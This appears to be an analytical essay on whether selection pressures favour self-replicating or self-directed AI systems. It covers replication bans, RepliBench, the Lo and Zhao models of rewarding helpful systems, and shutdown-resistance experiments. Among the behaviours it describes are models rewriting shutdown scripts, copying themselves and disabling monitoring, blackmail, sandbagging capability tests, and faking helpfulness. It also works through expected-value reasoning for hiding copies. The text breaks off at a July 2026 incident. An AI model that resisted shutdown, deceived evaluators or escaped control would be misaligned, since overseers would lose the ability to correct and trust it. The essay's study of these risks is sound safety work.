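Testing can miss rare failures that become frequent once a system is widely copied. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. A million copies performing one task a day would produce about ten failures daily. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals only by their appearance and behaviour. But unlike a dog breeder, a developer that misses a rare fault may release a million copies of the system that has it.

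The reply also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that this principle covers the harms of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He is more open to a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

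Like Müller and colleagues, Boudry wants to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, and he expects that somebody will eventually release them anyway, by accident or on purpose. The two sides still disagree about how soon this might happen and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without an explicit instruction to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes a move to the ecosystem setting possible.

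Boudry expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with viruses is useful, but the one with parasites is weaker, because a parasite that kills every host dies too. An AI system would stop depending on people once it could maintain its hardware and power supply without them.

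One of Boudry's readers supports him with the better point that feral dogs are still far less hostile to people than wolves are, because they inherit traits from domesticated ancestors. Escaped AI systems would also start out with whatever docility their developers had given them. How long that docility lasted would depend on how many generations passed and how much each one changed.

### How faithful the copying has to be

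Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that complex adaptations require more than competition among things that reproduce. These things must also differ greatly in their traits and in how many offspring they leave, and the link between the two must persist. Offspring must inherit the traits very accurately, and births must repeatedly replace much of the population.

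He bases this on an equation by the geneticist George Price:

change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is a type's fitness divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The equation can be applied to AI by scoring each system 1 if it is hard to remove and 0 if it is easy, so that the average score is the share of systems that are hard to remove. If that share is one half, and the easy systems leave 95 copies for every 100 that the hard ones leave, the average is 97.5 and the hard ones have a relative fitness of 100/97.5, or about 1.026. The covariance is ½ × 1.026 − ½ × 1 = 0.013, so the share of hard-to-remove systems rises by 1.3 percentage points in one generation.

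If every system is identical, the covariance between traits and replication is zero, so a limit on replication can work by reducing variation as well as copying.

This form of the equation assumes that offspring inherit the trait. Yudkowsky gives the example of companies, which compete and sometimes create new companies that resemble them only loosely. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, selection can accumulate at most four generations' worth of change.

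Poor inheritance can stop a trait from spreading. Suppose a rare trait has the same advantage, 100 copies to 95, but some of the copies lose it in each generation because developers retrain them. If 2% lose it, 98 copies with the trait remain for every 95 that other systems leave, and the trait spreads. If 10% lose it, only 90 remain, and the trait dies out. Developers can therefore eliminate the trait without catching every copy, as long as they remove it faster than selection spreads it, which here means from more than 5% of copies per generation.

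Computers copy files almost perfectly, so AI systems meet the requirement for accurate inheritance more easily than companies do. Time is a greater obstacle. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. An AI trait with the same advantage would take 768 years to spread if each generation were a yearly release, or about two years if systems were copied daily.

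A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can do harm without building anything complex. For example, if tiny robots copy themselves until a circuit stops them, a single mutation that breaks the circuit in one robot could start a population that never stops copying itself. Similarly, if 1,000 AI systems obey a limit on copying and the number of copies of one faulty system doubles every day, those copies will outnumber the others after ten days.

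This objection matters more for AI than for simple machines. Yudkowsky says that human designers, not selection, supply most of the complex features of companies. Training supplies the complex features of AI systems. A language model may already be able to write software, plan and persuade, so selection would only have to favour the systems that use these abilities to spread.

Yudkowsky also describes a safeguard that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggested for self-copying machines. Designers would encrypt the copying instructions so that changing any part of them scrambled the rest. A damaged copy would then fail instead of passing on a slight variation. A data centre could similarly run only AI files that exactly match an approved original. This would stop accidental changes from accumulating, but most variation in AI comes from people who change a model on purpose,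 so each new version would also need approval.

### What a limit could cover

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A public call in September 2025 asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and suggested self-replication as one example. Müller and colleagues want to control replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they work against deception.

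These proposals combine several possible limits. A ban on *self-copying* stops a system from starting new copies on its own initiative. A limit on *self-modification* stops it from changing its own weights or instructions, or those of its successors, which reduces variation. A rule against *unregistered deployment* also applies to people, who would have to record the version and origin of any powerful system they run, so that inspectors could find all related systems if one turned out to be dangerous.

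A ban on AI systems copying themselves would still let people breed any system they like, so Müller and colleagues also ask for central control. Registration covers human breeders, but it is much harder to enforce. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so complete control would require governments to stop such releases or supervise the computers that can run powerful models. Control covering every country would come close to Bostrom's singleton, at least in this area.

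The rules would also need to define copying. Companies already run many copies of a model at once, and their software can start more when demand rises, without a person approving each one. A workable rule might require a person to approve a maximum number of copies and forbid the model to raise it. The more often people raise the maximum because the system is profitable, the less their approval restrains selection.

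In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. They propose assessing how far a deployed system, including the software around the model, can evolve. A chatbot that forgets each conversation might then need no special controls, while an agent that rewrites its own instructions and starts new agents would need many.

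Developers already act as breeders when they withhold or retrain a model that behaves badly, or stop training it, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

### Measuring the ability to replicate

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench to track whether AI systems could replicate without help. The tests cover obtaining resources, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, running that copy on another computer, and keeping it running. Models attempt the tasks in an isolated environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

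The first round tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many tasks, but the institute concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves. They had trouble with identity checks, for example.

The AI Security Institute tested five models again in the third quarter of 2025. It found that several of the abilities were improving, but its researchers stressed that this was only in controlled, simplified environments. The institute included its work on replication in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, according to its factsheet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the increases as fast. Both rounds of testing predate the much more capable models of 2026.

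RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. A model that cannot do one of the necessary parts probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do every part might still fail to combine them. If replication takes five steps and a model completes each 80% of the time, it completes all five only about 33% of the time. Raising each step to 95% raises the total to 77%. Because fairly small improvements at each step can make replication much more likely to succeed, a developer that relies on its model's inability to replicate may have little warning before it needs stronger controls.

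### When control is imperfect

The unauthorised copies that people miss are the ones that go on to reproduce. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance and conclude that any imperfect control will select for ways around it.

If 1,000 unauthorised copies of an AI system each become three every week, and defenders find and delete 80% of all copies weekly, each copy leaves an average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 survivors and the population shrinks. If there is also one copy of a variant that the search finds only 60% of the time, it leaves an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 survivors, so the variant spreads. After ten weeks, the original type and the variant have about six copies each. After twenty weeks, the original type has almost certainly gone, while the variant has about 38 copies and is still growing.

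Because each copy triples in this example, defenders need to find more than two-thirds of every type, but not every copy. They can also act before a harder-to-find type appears. A search that found 95% of the original copies would probably eliminate all 1,000 within about four weeks, leaving less time for a variant to arise. People eradicated smallpox without catching every case at once. A strong enough response can end an outbreak before resistance develops, although Müller and colleagues are right that imperfect control selects for resistance.

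A ban on copying would not end selection among existing AI systems, since people could still delete some and keep others. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* support the broader idea that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. For example, if companies retire 10% of their easily replaced AI systems each year and 5% of the entangled ones, a population that starts evenly divided is about 63% entangled after ten years. But without new copies or modifications, deletion can only change the proportions of existing variants, not create new ones.

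### An agent with a use for copies

Antibiotic resistance arises because a few bacteria happen to survive, but an AI agent that can reason could look for a gap in the controls before it made any copies. If its first attempt succeeded, people would not see the gradual increase in escapes that selection would produce.

Such an agent would have a reason to try. In the switch example, suppose that the agent cannot reach its off switch but can make a hidden copy, at a loss of 1 unit. If someone shuts down the original, the copy can still achieve 8 of the 10 units.

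- Making no copy yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
- Making a copy yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 − 1 = 8.

The copy works like insurance. If people catch the agent's attempt to copy itself with probability *d* and shut down everything, leaving it with nothing, the attempt has an expected payoff of 8 × (1 − *d*). The agent gains from trying whenever *d* is below 37.5%. It decides using its own estimate of *d*, and a more capable agent may correctly expect that people are less likely to catch it.

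Boudry and Friederich consider an agent that hides its selfishness so that its breeders will keep it. They reply that this explanation is circular, because the agent must already be selfish to want to deceive its breeders. Their reply counts against the claim that selection created the selfishness, but not against the possibility that an agent might reason that it should hide its plans, or copy itself, to protect whatever goal it was given.

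Utility indifference would help by removing an agent's reason to copy itself as insurance against shutdown. If the agent values shutdown and continued operation equally, at 10 units, and making a copy uses 1 unit, it expects 10 without the copy and 9 with it, so it makes none. But it might still have a reason to make copies to get more work done, for example if two copies could achieve 18 units where one achieves 10. It would then need a separate reason to respect a limit on copying, such as a goal of keeping its operators in control.

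An agent can also gather resources without copying itself. It could run on more computers as one large system, or acquire money and influence. A register that counted copies would still show only one. Regulators could limit the computing power each system may use, but the agent would have a reason to get around that limit too.

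## Rewarding helpful systems so that selection favours them

People may not be able to approve every copy of an AI system, but they can affect which systems spread by choosing which ones to help. If they repair, fund and supply the systems that serve them, those systems could grow faster than their rivals, and competition would then favour helpfulness instead of reducing it.

Hendrycks argued without a formal model that selection favours selfish AI, and Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) asked for one. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) present a model in which people respond to what AI systems do. They find that selection can favour helpful systems, but only if people direct their help accurately and the systems continue to need it.

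### Helpfulness as insurance

In this model, a lineage consists of many copies, each either *aligned* or *self-directed*. An aligned copy spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, while a self-directed copy spends everything on producing more copies. The aligned copy therefore grows more slowly in normal times, and this difference is called its cost of alignment.

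Helping people might make them richer and better able to support AI, but this alone does not favour the systems that help. Suppose aligned copies give up 10% of their growth, and their work makes the economy so productive that every lineage grows by an extra 20%. An aligned lineage then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and a self-directed one by 1.2. Both do better than before, but the aligned lineage still leaves only 90 copies for every 100 its rival leaves, so it needs a benefit that its rivals do not share in order to keep up.

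People can reward helpful systems by repairing them. Copies in a lineage use the same weights, data centres and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all at once. If people restore only the copies that have helped them, and a lineage cannot restore itself, an entirely self-directed lineage dies out the first time a fault stops every copy.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example of why a lineage gains by mixing two kinds of behaviour. Only copies that pursue their task reproduce in 80% of generations, and only copies that follow a rule of conduct reproduce in the other 20%. A copy that always pursues its task succeeds 80% of the time, but if every copy does so, the lineage disappears the first time only rule-followers can reproduce. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then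 succeeds only 68% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to repairs. Suppose alignment costs 10% and there is one shared failure in 50 generations, after which people restore every aligned copy and nothing else. The final size of a lineage, compared with one that paid no cost and that people restored completely, depends on its share of aligned copies:

- With no aligned copies, it is 0.
- With 20% aligned, it is 0.2 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 7.4%.
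- With all copies aligned, it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%.

The mixed lineage ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned one. Alignment works like insurance here, and the lineage does best with only limited alignment.

### How much alignment selection favours

Lo and Zhao's main theorem gives the share of aligned copies that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run. It uses these quantities:

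- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, where a generation is one cycle of training and deployment.
- *c* is the cost of alignment, as a share of normal growth.
- *s* is the accuracy of *targeting*. People help an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* is the difference between those two probabilities, 2*s* − 1.
- *B* is the reward people give in normal times, as a share of a self-directed copy's growth.
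- *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself after a failure, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

If *s* is ½, people help both kinds of copy equally and selection favours zero alignment. If *s* is higher and *rB* is at least *c*, selection favours full alignment, because the extra reward offsets *c* even when nothing fails. When *s* is 90%, *r* is 0.8, so if *c* is 10%, the reward *B* must be at least 12.5%. At that reward, an aligned copy gets 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 1.0125 and a self-directed copy gets 1 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.0125, so they are level in normal times and the aligned copy is ahead after a failure.

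If people offer no reward in normal times and only repair systems after failures, the best aligned share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*a*/*r*

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance, and it is also the upper limit on *f*. If *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10, the aligned share cannot exceed 20%.

The second term subtracts the repairs that reach self-directed copies by mistake. With the same *p* and *c* and no self-repair, the aligned share falls to about 15% when targeting is 95% accurate, to about 8% at 90% accuracy, and to zero at 85%. Good evaluators could therefore direct most help correctly and still not make selection favour alignment.

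The third term subtracts what a lineage can do for itself. Even with perfect targeting, if a lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, its aligned share is at best about 10%. If it can do so a fifth as well, that share falls to almost zero. A lineage can therefore lose its incentive to help long before it is fully independent.

### When some alignment is too little

Selection might favour some help for people, but not enough to keep them alive. Suppose AI systems vastly outnumber people and their activity dominates human life. If aligned activity benefits people as much as self-directed activity harms them, more than half of all AI activity must be aligned for the human population to keep growing. If the harm is only half as large as the benefit, more than a third must be aligned.

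Whether people then die out depends on how independent the AI systems are. If AI can outgrow the human population without human repairs, people decline towards extinction while selection continues to favour some alignment. If AI lineages cannot repair themselves at all, their numbers collapse when too few people are left to repair them, and the human population can recover.

Chance affects the outcome between these extremes, because a larger human population can repair more systems, which makes alignment more valuable. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when failures occurred. Alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of the simulations. In their example, several early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to grow large enough.

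They also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from wide ranges, again with no self-repair and no reward in normal times. Alignment was sufficient in 2.4% of them. Making the range more favourable for one parameter at a time raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and doing so for all four raised it to 99.7%. With the original ranges, adding a reward of 20% in normal times raised it from 2.4% to 36.4%.

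Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages are theoretical thresholds, not forecasts or probabilities of survival. Nobody has a record of shared failures from which to estimate *p*, the other quantities are also hard to measure, and the limit *p*/*c* depends on what counts as a generation. The effect of regular rewards is more useful than the exact figures, because people can choose to reward helpful systems but are unlikely to want more failures.

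### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can rely on self-repair instead of helping people. Suppose alignment reduces a copy's growth by 10%, people target their help with 95% accuracy, and they restore one copy for each copy they choose. An aligned copy then gains 0.9 of a copy after a failure, or 9 copies per unit of growth given up. If self-repair yields more than 9 copies per unit, selection favours lineages that rely on it alone and stop helping people. Below that threshold, selection favours lineages that do no self-repair, so a small improvement in self-repair technology can end alignment abruptly.

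Growth in the AI population can also weaken the incentive, even without new technology. If people can do only a limited amount of repair, each copy gets less help as the population grows. With perfect targeting and the earlier values of *p* and *c*, the best aligned share for a lineage with *a* at 5% is about 15%. If four times as many copies share the same amount of human help, *a* rises to 20% and the best aligned share falls to 0.4%.

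People may also stop evaluating systems, because checking which ones really help takes effort and everyone benefits when more systems are aligned, including those who did no checking. Suppose a company spends 10 on checking and creates benefits of 50, spread evenly over 100 companies. It gets back only 0.5, so it does better by leaving the work to others. If every company does this, rewards will reach helpful systems no more often than by chance.

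Companies might keep enough of the benefit to make checking worthwhile, but only if many others check too. With the same *p* and *c* and no self-repair, if those who check are right 95% of the time and everyone else helps at random, selection does not favour any alignment until about 79% of people check. Below that level, checking brings an individual no benefit, so careful evaluation may never become established.

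Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two inherited types whose numbers depend on how many children they have. This poorly describes how people will behave over the next few decades, because laws and institutions can change much faster than human populations. For example, a government could solve the free-riding problem within its own country by taxing everyone to pay for evaluation.

Suppliers could still compete for AI systems' business. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that an AI's dependence on a supplier protects people only if other suppliers cannot undercut that one. If ten companies can repair a system and only nine of them insist on good behaviour, the system can go to the tenth.

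### Penalties that favour appearances

People can also penalise systems that do not help. In Lo and Zhao's version, evaluators classify each copy, and people prevent a share *π* of the copying by any that the evaluators classify as self-directed. The evaluators are wrong with probability *ε*. Four types of system compete, and in the paper's example they have these costs:

- *Self-directed* systems do not help and accept the risk of a penalty.
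- *Compliant* systems help at a cost of 10%, and sometimes suffer a penalty by mistake.
- *Display* systems spend 15% on looking helpful without helping, and avoid the penalty.
- *Escape* systems spend 20% on copying themselves outside the channels people control.

If evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, the types grow as follows, where 1 is the growth of a self-directed system without any penalty:

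| Type of system | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Fastest type | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

Genuine compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. With a weaker penalty, systems do better by ignoring people. A harsher one hurts compliant systems whenever evaluators penalise them by mistake, while display systems are never penalised. If escape took less effort than display, a harsh penalty would favour escape.

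The lower limit is *c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*) and the upper limit is (*d* − *c*)/(*ε*(1 − *c*)), where *d* is the cost of display or escape, whichever is lower. Halving the evaluators' error rate to 5% raises the upper limit above 1, so even a total ban on copying would favour compliance. But if the error rate stays at 10% and display costs only 11%, the upper limit falls to 0.111, which is below the lower limit, so no penalty favours real help. Regulators would therefore gain more from improving evaluation and making help harder to fake than from increasing penalties.

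Poor evaluation does more harm when systems search for their own improvements. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao model systems that generate variants of themselves and keep the best ones. If the standard for "best" is wrong, generating more variants leads the systems to the wrong behaviour sooner, even while their measured performance improves.

To restrict AI, people also need to be able to do without it. This independence helps them only when AI fails. Suppose it puts people at a 30% disadvantage, and failures that harm only dependent people occur in 3% of human generations. By the same logic as *p*/*c*, selection among people favours a 10% share of independence. If fully independent people could impose a penalty of 0.5, people with this share could impose only 0.05, too little to outweigh a 10% disadvantage to a system from being aligned. More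 reliable AI could thus leave people less able to control it.

### How fast alignment fades

Penalties work only while people control the copying of AI systems. Once that control ends, systems that only made a show of compliance are as self-directed as before, and compliant systems survive only if the remaining rewards favour them.

Lo and Zhao give an example in which aligned systems have a 5% disadvantage in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If people no longer distinguish helpful systems from others, and failures are very rare, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones falls in that time to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its starting value.

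Their simulations show a much slower decline in the aligned share. They first let a population adapt to penalties and rewards for 40 AI generations, then removed both and averaged the results over 500 sequences of failures. Over the next 50 AI generations, the average aligned share was at least 87% in each of three cases, although selection was moving it towards 48%, 20% and 38%. It took a median of between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to come close to those levels.

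Part of the gap exists because 7.7% is a ratio, while 87% is a share. A large majority shrinks slowly at first. In the earlier example of a 5% handicap, helpful systems that started at 99% would still make up about 88% after 50 generations.

The rest comes from what people do after control ends. In the quick example, helping brings no advantage. In the simulations, people still directed most repairs to aligned copies, and lineages could not restore themselves, so every failure cut back the self-directed ones. Selection also acted on many types that differed only slightly in their aligned shares and grew at similar rates.

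A slow decline gives people time to act, but it can also mislead them. The case heading for 20% looked safe for the whole first human generation, even though the required share in that example was a third. It is therefore better to set up targeted repairs before control ends than to wait for signs of trouble. If people start late, aligned systems may already be rare and need a long time to recover.

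Training can also undo good conduct without competition between lineages. Brennan and colleagues study an agent that learns from experience how often people reward it for following a rule. Suppose following the rule was rewarded in 90 of its first 100 experiences, so it follows the rule 90% of the time. After 80 more experiences in a test environment that rewards only finishing the task, it follows the rule half the time. An agent with ten times as much early experience needs 800 such experiences to fall to the same level. But the first agent breaks the rule a quarter of the time after only 20 experiences in the test environment, so an agent that resists a complete reversal can still commit violations.

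Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition that later experience cannot undo. Brennan and colleagues recommend this where a single violation would be ruinous and people know what the rule should be. The second condition matters because the agent cannot correct a mistaken prohibition.

### If the systems plan ahead

Each system in Lo and Zhao's model inherits a fixed chance of helping people, and lineages with higher chances spread. These systems do not reason about rewards, but Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable ones might anticipate selection pressures, change their behaviour deliberately, or influence the institutions that evaluate them.

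Rewards could work sooner on agents that can plan. Selection may need hundreds of generations to spread a rare helpful type, but an agent that knows people restore helpful systems has a reason to help immediately, whatever its goal is. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an AI too powerful to punish would have some reason to look after people if it benefited from what they produced. A ruler who expects to tax a country for many years has a similar reason not to ruin it.

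On this argument, the short time horizons recommended for bounding an AI's objective could backfire, because a powerful AI that ignored the future would have no reason to preserve people's ability to produce. This is a fair warning about an AI that already has power, but short horizons are meant to keep an AI from seeking it. Even under a powerful AI that valued future production, people would be worse off than if they could impose credible sanctions, and the AI would restrain itself only while it needed what they produced.

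The same foresight lets an agent work out when to stop helping. Suppose it gets 9 units per generation while it helps people and relies on their repairs, and would get 10 if it could repair itself. Building its own repair system takes 2 units per generation for ten generations, and the agent would need 20 more generations to recover those 20 units. A lineage that started building such a system by chance would grow more slowly for ten generations and might lose to its rivals before it benefited. An agent that plans a hundred generations ahead would build the system on purpose and keep helping people until the system was ready.

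Until then, people cannot use its record to distinguish it from a system that cares about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about training, that nearly identical behaviour can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motives behind it. Targeting rewards more accurately does not protect people if the targeting measures only past behaviour. They would go on rewarding the agent, and each reward would help it become independent. It could then stop helping within a single generation, without the slow decline that Lo and Zhao simulate.

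Capability tests may not reveal that moment in advance. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that if people would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, the AI has a reason to do badly on the test. Testing will therefore not show people its capability when they need to know it.

Copies that reason alike may also make the same choice, which removes the advantage of mixing. Lo and Zhao calculate that if every copy in a lineage acts together, selection favours either full alignment or none. With *p* at 0.02, *c* at 0.10 and perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment only if a lineage restores itself less than about 0.6% as well as people can. When copies act independently, some alignment survives until that figure reaches 20%.

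Once an agent could succeed without people, people would have to offer it more than it expected to gain by taking over. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. It would reject any offer of less than half the universe, and might not believe a larger offer. An agent that disliked risk would accept less. If its utility were the square root of its share, a guaranteed quarter of the universe would be worth √0.25 = 0.5, the same as a 50% chance of all of it. Rewards could therefore work much better on agents that developers had first made risk-averse.

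Binding an AI to its promises early could also help. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that a device for doing this is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage. For example, developers might keep backup weights and the means of restoring them with separate organisations, so that no system can repair itself. Developers would then have to leave repairs to people even after automation became cheaper and faster, when they and their competitors would be tempted to automate.

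## Evidence on which explanation fits present systems

Whether an AI system would plan its way to independence or acquire the habit of seeking it is partly a question for experiments. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in simulated settings where somebody is about to shut them down or replace them. Some models resist, and there are three main explanations:

- *Task explanation*: the model works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. This is the reasoning route on a small scale.
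- *Training explanation*: training rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, and it treats shutdown as one more obstacle.
- *Prompt explanation*: the instructions did not make clear what mattered most, or the situation resembled a familiar story about a machine that refuses to be switched off.

The training explanation partly resembles the selection route, because rewards strengthen whatever behaviour worked, whether or not the model reasons about it. But training selects among one model's behaviours, while the selection route concerns which systems people copy and keep. The two connect when a developer reuses a training recipe for the next model.

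### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that in the first trials OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100.

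A later version covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Chin, however, reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under the strongest instruction, so its response to clear instructions is uncertain.

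All these models are more than a year old. Their behaviour fits the task explanation well. In terms of the switch example, the chance of shutdown (*p*) was close to 1 and the loss from interfering (*c*) was close to zero, so even a weak preference for solving the remaining problems would favour resistance. Their behaviour fits the prompt explanation equally well, because a model told to solve every problem has been given no reason to stop.

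Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, so it is weak evidence about a system whose actions would lead to a catastrophe.

### What clearer instructions can show

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in Palisade's test. It concludes that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when the prompt gave priority to shutdown.

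Thorstad reports that the team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them that shutting down simply meant running the command as usual. Resistance also disappeared when the prompt explained that the models were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model with a general drive to survive should have resisted more on learning this. Palisade did find more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, so the evidence against such a drive is good but not conclusive.

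These results do not distinguish between the prompt explanation and the task explanation. If a model's goal is to follow its instructions, clearer instructions change what it is trying to achieve. A model that reasoned perfectly would resist shutdown when only solving the problems mattered, and comply when allowing shutdown mattered more.

A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argued that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown would help, but does not treat that as reason enough to override an explicit order. Another replied that the experiment supports only a narrow version of instrumental convergence, limited to cases where shutdown blocks the task at hand. Under a general version, training would lead the model to preserve itself across many situations.

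For a better test, researchers could give a model a goal through fine-tuning, then tell it to shut down without mentioning any task. If ambiguous instructions are the whole problem, the model should comply. Palisade suspects that reinforcement learning on maths and coding teaches models to work around obstacles, because it mostly rewards the final answer. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's shutdown behaviour before and after such training. Neither Thorstad nor Chin reports either test.

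An older experiment comes closest to removing the task. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that a new model would replace it. o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2% of tests, and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Chin reports that without the strong wording, o1 still tried to disable its monitoring, but in less than 1% of tests. The strong wording therefore accounts for most of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it.

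### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*, its term for AI agents deliberately harming the organisation they work for. It gave sixteen models from several developers an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The researchers had removed the less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

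*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post, applies Google DeepMind's explanation to these results. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation here than in the maths test, because some models used blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over their goal, and an explicit instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

A more plausible explanation is that the model was continuing a familiar story, since a secret affair and a deadline suggest blackmail as the next step in the plot. But a model that was only continuing a story should resort to blackmail at least as often when it thinks the situation is invented. Claude resorted to blackmail much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This counts against the story explanation and also raises the possibility that models behave better when they suspect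 a test.

Newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. In a follow-up in May 2026, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Chin gives only the combined result, and the principles may account for most of the drop. If stories can reduce blackmail, other stories may have helped to cause it. Training one copy on the stories and another on the principles would help to show which mattered.

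In a later update in 2026, Anthropic described four other problems in tests of agents working independently: secretly tampering with code, helping a user commit fraud, altering transcripts to mislead later decisions, and encouraging a user to share private information. Chin takes these as signs that the same motive will reappear in new forms. That does not follow, because helping a user commit fraud need not protect the model or its goal.

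The near-zero scores support Boudry's comparison with dog breeding, because Anthropic found a behaviour it disliked and largely removed it from later generations. The scores are much weaker evidence about behaviours that nobody has thought to test for.

### Models that protect other models

In experiments by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. The prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to protect themselves without such emphasis, which companies rarely include in their prompts.

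The task explanation fits this result poorly, because shutting down a different system does not obviously stop the model from doing its own work. Training might explain the result if models learn to treat other agents as colleagues. The prompt might also explain it, since loyalty between machines is another familiar story. Researchers could replace the other AI with an ordinary program scheduled for deletion. If the model protected that program too, it would probably be resisting deletion in general rather than acting out of loyalty to a colleague.

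### Selection without reasoning

None of these tests could detect the selection route, because each examines a model at one moment, with no copying between rounds. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a simulation with copying but no reasoning. A controller with only twenty adjustable numbers helps steer a body around a virtual dish. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller replaces it.

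The controllers receive no reward and no instruction to find food, but in one version of the dish the share of time they spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. In another version, selection produced a constant backward push that Shkolnikov had not intended, which kept the body close to the food without using its sensors.

Shkolnikov's result is good evidence that selection can produce persistence in controllers too simple to plan. But Shkolnikov built in the rule that controllers near food last longer. Whether anything similar happens to language models depends on what leads developers and users to keep them.

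### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed evidence about agents outside a staged shutdown test comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but did not, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what they did.

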